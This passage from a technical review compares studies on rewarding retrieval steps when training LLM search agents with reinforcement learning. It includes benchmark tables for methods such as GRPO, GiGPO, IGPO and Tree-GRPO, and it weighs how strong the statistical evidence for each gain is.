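| Coverage with prerequisites, local | 49.37 | 56.84 | 52.96 |
| Answer match, local | 49.33 | 58.03 | 53.51 |
| Coverage, local but shuffled | 47.34 | 57.49 | 52.22 |
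| Answer match, local but shuffled | 44.58 | 56.68 | 50.39 |

Local credit beat trajectory-wide credit for all three signals. Local coverage did best, scoring 3.1 points above the outcome reward alone, and most of that gain came from the multi-step questions.

The last two rows show whether the credit has to go to the search that earned it. The program shuffled the credits among rollouts of the same question at the same position, so training used the same amounts but attached them to the wrong queries. This lowered the score by 2.1 points for coverage and 3.1 for answer match.

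The shuffled runs also give a rough idea of how much chance matters. The credits at each position add up to about zero, so credits assigned at random average about zero for each query, and the model learns almost nothing about which searches were good. Yet one shuffled run finished 1.0 point above the outcome-only model and the other finished 0.9 below it. Huang and colleagues read the first result as a sign that coverage helps somewhat even when the credit goes to the wrong searches. It could equally be ordinary variation between training runs, which they did not measure because they repeated none of the runs.

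If chance can move a result by a point in either direction, the gains of 1.4 to 1.6 points from trajectory-wide credit are weak evidence, and the 3.1 points from local coverage are fairly good evidence. All six unshuffled versions beat the baseline, which strengthens the evidence, but they are all compared with the same baseline run. If that run scored low by chance, it would inflate every gain. The seven benchmarks also informed decisions during development, so the gains may be somewhat smaller on new questions.

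The evidence about prerequisites is weaker. Huang and colleagues conclude that requiring them helps when the credit is added to the total, but the difference is 0.18 points. They also conclude that requiring them hurts when the credit is local. That difference is 1.4 points, but the two signals differed in only 310 of 7,680 sampled training trajectories, or 4 per cent. Such rare differences could still matter, because GRPO magnifies small differences within a group, but chance is at least as good an explanation.

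### Finding evidence and using it

On 1,200 further questions with annotated evidence, local coverage credit raised mean coverage from 27.5 to 32.0 per cent. The number of questions on which the model found none of the evidence fell from 616 to 551, and the number on which it found all of it rose from 142 to 167. The average number of searches barely changed, from 2.45 to 2.55, so the improvement came mainly from better queries. Some of the improvement may come from familiarity with the passages, since 507 of these questions share evidence with the training set, and training rewarded the model for retrieving those passages.

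There was little sign that the model used the evidence better. When Huang and colleagues compared answers at the same level of coverage, the two models had similar F1. This would be expected, since the credit applies only to the words of the query. Training a model to use evidence better would need a signal on the reasoning that follows the search, such as the one in VERITAS.

### Are ties where step credit matters most?

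Huang and colleagues found that local coverage credit helped more in groups whose answers differed than in tied groups, where every rollout has the same outcome. The model scored 54.02 with credit only in groups whose answers differed, nearly as much as with credit everywhere, but 52.07 with credit only in tied groups. *ARBOR* (2026), which scores the search process against a reusable set of rubrics, argues that process rewards matter most in tied groups, but this was not the case for the signals Huang and colleagues tested.

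A sample of their training data suggests why. Of 768 groups, 332 had tied answers, but the rollouts in a tied group had usually also made the same progress. Coverage with prerequisites separated the rollouts in only 63 of the 332 tied groups, and answer match separated them in 49. Scoring other qualities of the search might reveal more differences to reward. Harder questions might too, because rollouts can fail on them after making different amounts of progress towards the answer.

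### The sceptical evidence

An earlier experiment found little benefit from rewarding retrieval. In *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents*, Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2025) gave a bonus of 0.1 to correctly formatted trajectories that had a wrong answer but retrieved at least one passage containing the reference answer. The table shows average exact match on the seven benchmarks that Huang and colleagues later used, although the samples of questions differ.

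| Model and training method | Without the bonus | With the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, PPO | 0.389 | 0.340 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, GRPO | 0.382 | 0.385 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, PPO | 0.434 | 0.419 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO | 0.420 | 0.410 |

Larger bonuses made the results worse. Jin, Yoon and colleagues suggest that the model already learns to search well from the outcome reward, because a search that finds the right passage usually leads to a correct answer.

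Their bonus is also close to the weakest possible form of step credit. It applies to the whole trajectory, and only when the answer is wrong, so it mainly narrows the gap in reward between failure and success. It doesn't distinguish correct answers the model looked up from ones it guessed. The most similar setup tested by Huang and colleagues adds answer match to the total reward. It rewards retrieval whether or not the answer is right, and it raised F1 by 1.4 points. The two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because neither found a large benefit from trajectory-wide credit and only one tried local credit.

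In *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols*, Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested methods that credit single steps. They rebuilt Search-R1's plain outcome reward, Tree-GRPO, IGPO and GiGPO in the same code. GiGPO compares steps from different rollouts that had reached a similar point. The outcome reward had the highest average score in three of the five combinations of model and search format, and GiGPO and Tree-GRPO each had the highest in one.

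They also checked whether training had improved the queries themselves. At each step of a trained model's trajectory, they had the untrained model write a query from the same search history, then compared how many of the annotated supporting documents each query retrieved.

| Method | Query recall, untrained (%) | Query recall, trained (%) | Searches per question | Exact match (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
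| Search-R1 (outcome only) | 41.7 | 37.2 | 2.00 | 64.0 |
| GiGPO | 40.0 | 49.6 | 1.67 | 63.5 |
| IGPO | 43.6 | 43.1 | 3.00 | 66.1 |
| Tree-GRPO | 42.6 | 39.8 | 2.05 | 59.5 |

Query recall fell with three of the four methods, so training a search agent doesn't necessarily make it better at searching. The outcome reward produced the largest drop, while IGPO's was only half a point, so the result doesn't support using the outcome reward instead. It also doesn't contradict Huang and colleagues, because coverage rewards finding annotated evidence and none of the four methods does.

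A step reward can improve one part of the search while distorting another. The model trained with GiGPO wrote better queries, which raised recall by almost ten points, but it made the fewest searches and was slightly less accurate than the one trained with the outcome reward. Zhao, Ding and colleagues attribute this to a discount in GiGPO that favours steps near the end of a trajectory, which encourages the model to finish early. IGPO rewards any search that raises the probability of the right answer, and its model learned to keep searching, but 40 per cent of what it retrieved repeated earlier results.

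Their rankings also change with batch size, which has nothing to do with credit assignment. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 32 questions per training batch, Tree-GRPO came first with 41.3 and the outcome reward third with 39.6. With 64 questions per batch, the outcome reward came first with 44.9 and Tree-GRPO last with 38.3.

### Retrieval and accuracy in stronger agents

The case for rewarding retrieval assumes that better retrieval leads to better answers. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examined this assumption in six much larger models. Each model answered the 830 questions in BrowseComp-Plus, a version of BrowseComp with a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents. People have marked which of these documents are relevant to each question. All six models used the same retriever and could take up to 128 turns.

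| Agent | Accuracy (%) | Answer-bearing documents retrieved (%) | Median searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 38.0 | 52.0 | 33 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 52.2 | 64.2 | 30 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 55.2 | 63.0 | 19 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 68.6 | 75.4 | 21 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 69.2 | 78.2 | 22 |
| GLM 5.1 | 74.1 | 78.7 | 14 |

The correlation between accuracy and the share of relevant documents found within 25 searches was 0.99. It was the same for the figures in the table, which use a stricter definition of relevance. The amount of text an agent had accumulated by the end was almost unrelated to its accuracy.

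Even with only six points, a correlation this high is unlikely to be an accident. If the agents were a random sample, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 0.91 to almost 1. But the agents differ in more than recall. A more capable model may write better queries and also reason better about the results, in which case recall and accuracy would rise together even if recall contributed little to accuracy. We also can't use the correlation to predict how much accuracy would rise if training improved one model's recall and changed nothing else. Liu, Zhu and colleagues treat the correlation as descriptive for much the same reason.

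Their comparison within questions is better evidence. On 366 questions, some agents retrieved a document that contained enough to derive the answer and others did not. The agents that retrieved one were right 73.8 per cent of the time, compared with 2.2 per cent for the rest. The difficulty of the question can't explain this gap, but the ability of the agent could, since a model that knows more about a subject can also search it better. Still, 2.2 per cent is so low that retrieving such a document must be close to necessary on these questions.

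Retrieving such a document is not enough. Depending on the agent, 36 to 52 per cent of the errors came after the agent had retrieved one. Even a perfect reward for retrieval would leave many of those errors, which fits the finding that coverage credit did little to improve the use of evidence.

### What could reconcile the findings

Model size alone does not explain which models gained from step credit, because the 4-billion-parameter model that gained lies between the two sizes that did not. The models' abilities before training probably matter more. Jin, Yoon and colleagues used base models, which first had to learn to call the search engine, and rewarding the right format raised the 3B model's score under PPO from 0.303 to 0.389. Huang and colleagues started from a model that already followed instructions and could call tools, so the quality of its queries was more likely to limit its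 score. Some signals, such as IGPO's, also depend on the model's ability. IGPO scored 49.1 with Qwen3-8B and 29.7 with the base version of Qwen2.5-7B.

The document collection and the retriever have larger effects. Many of these experiments, including those by Jin, Yoon and colleagues, use a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. Zhao, Ding and colleagues found that this copy lacked evidence for 3,321 of their 9,000 training questions. The Search-R1 model still answered 1,697 of those correctly at least once, presumably from memory or by luck, and training rewarded whatever searches it had made. Adding the missing documents before training raised the four methods' scores by 2.1 to 5.8 points. It also made the methods easier to tell apart, widening the gap between the highest and lowest scores from about 1.5 points to almost five.

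A reward for retrieval can't work properly when the searched collection lacks the evidence, and an answer match may then reward passages that contain the right words by coincidence. Huang and colleagues avoided this problem by writing their questions from the same copy of Wikipedia that the model searched. The quality of the search engine also matters. When Jin, Yoon and colleagues replaced an exact index with a faster, approximate one, average exact match fell from 0.430 to 0.379, a bigger change than their retrieval bonus made in any run.

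Both papers used the same test benchmarks, so the length of the test questions can't explain their disagreement. However, their training questions differed. Jin, Yoon and colleagues trained on NQ, which has mostly single-fact questions, and HotpotQA, whose questions usually need two facts. Huang and colleagues wrote 14,000 questions, of which 8,200 needed three or four facts.

The number of searches per question matters more for whether these results extend to harder tasks. When a model makes two searches and gets the answer right, both probably helped, so sharing the credit equally does little harm. On BrowseComp-Plus, between 78 and 94 per cent of searches turned up no new evidence, so equal sharing mostly rewards searches that added nothing. Memory is also a much weaker substitute for searching there. Local coverage credit ought to help most on such tasks, but Huang and colleagues allowed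 only four turns per question, and nobody has tested their method on questions that take dozens of searches.

Such a test would need several training runs per condition and annotated evidence for long questions, which is expensive to produce. Until someone runs the test, a developer with a limited budget should first check that the evidence for every training question is in the collection. This check costs less than any step-level method, and the measured gain is at least as large.
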